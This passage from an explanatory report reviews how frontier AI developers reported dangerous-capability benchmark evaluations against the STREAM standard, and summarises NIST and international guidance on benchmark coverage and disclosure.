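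Results for individual benchmarks were worse than this combined record. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one benchmark but only 8 of 22 for another. The highest counts for any benchmark were 11 of 23 in the Opus 4 report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report.

In their reports on versions of the same virology test, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals. OpenAI also explained clearly how it had changed another test from multiple choice to open-ended. All three developers omitted example questions, full details of elicitation, and specific conditions that would have shown their conclusions wrong.

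Readers sometimes cannot judge what an evaluation covers if its report gives no example questions. Anthropic's report on Opus 4 included an evaluation with a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. Without an example, Reed and colleagues could not tell whether the questions tested recall of facts or the ability to reason and plan. One example, with sensitive details removed, would have helped without revealing the rest of the test.

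The choice of test format can also hide a gain. On a version of the virology test with one correct option per question, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which developed the test, later used its recommended format, in which a model must identify every correct option, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. A developer that used only the easier format to compare the two models under the EU's benchmark condition would have found no improvement.

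Deciding whether a report met a criterion took some judgement. For most benchmarks, two of the researchers assessed the report independently, and all three then discussed any disagreements. They also invited the companies to comment. McCaslin had helped write STREAM, so the comparison was not fully independent of the standard.

The results are not a guide to current practice, because all three reports came out before STREAM and Reed and colleagues chose them for being among the most detailed available. Anthropic's 2026 system cards contain some of the kinds of information that were missing, such as human results for the RNA test. But Mowshowitz complained that the Mythos 5.2 card set no clear bar for crossing CB-2, which is the same kind of omission that Reed and colleagues found in 2025.

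### US and international guidance

NIST's guidance is also voluntary. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft in January 2026 whose first part covers setting objectives and selecting benchmarks. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark*, under the draft evaluators should document what each benchmark measures and whether it measures the ability of interest directly or by proxy. They should also avoid conclusions beyond a benchmark's intended scope. This advice would discourage a developer from treating a score on written chemistry questions, good or bad, as evidence about laboratory work, but it does not specify which areas of chemistry to test.

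NIST is extending its guidance to other kinds of evaluation. It is accepting comments until 22 February 2027 on *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft about measuring uplift.

*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the January draft and addresses coverage more directly. The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU, and wrote the guidance for outside evaluators who use existing automated tests. It advises them to define what they are measuring, acknowledge what they have excluded, and measure each component of an ability separately. It also advises them to consider how well a benchmark covers the relevant tasks if it measures an ability directly, and to use threat models and expert knowledge to justify the connection if it is only a proxy.

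The network also warns that automation can push evaluators towards testing abilities that are easy to score automatically, a limitation that also applies to *CryptanalysisBench*. But the network's guidance covers only automated tests, leaving out red teaming, expert assessments and uplift studies, which provide much of the evidence about biological risk.

If model C's developer followed the advice to acknowledge exclusions, it would state that it had not tested the tenth subdomain. A regulator or an outside researcher would then know where to look. But the developer can only acknowledge an exclusion it is aware of, so the advice would not help if nobody had thought of the tenth subdomain.
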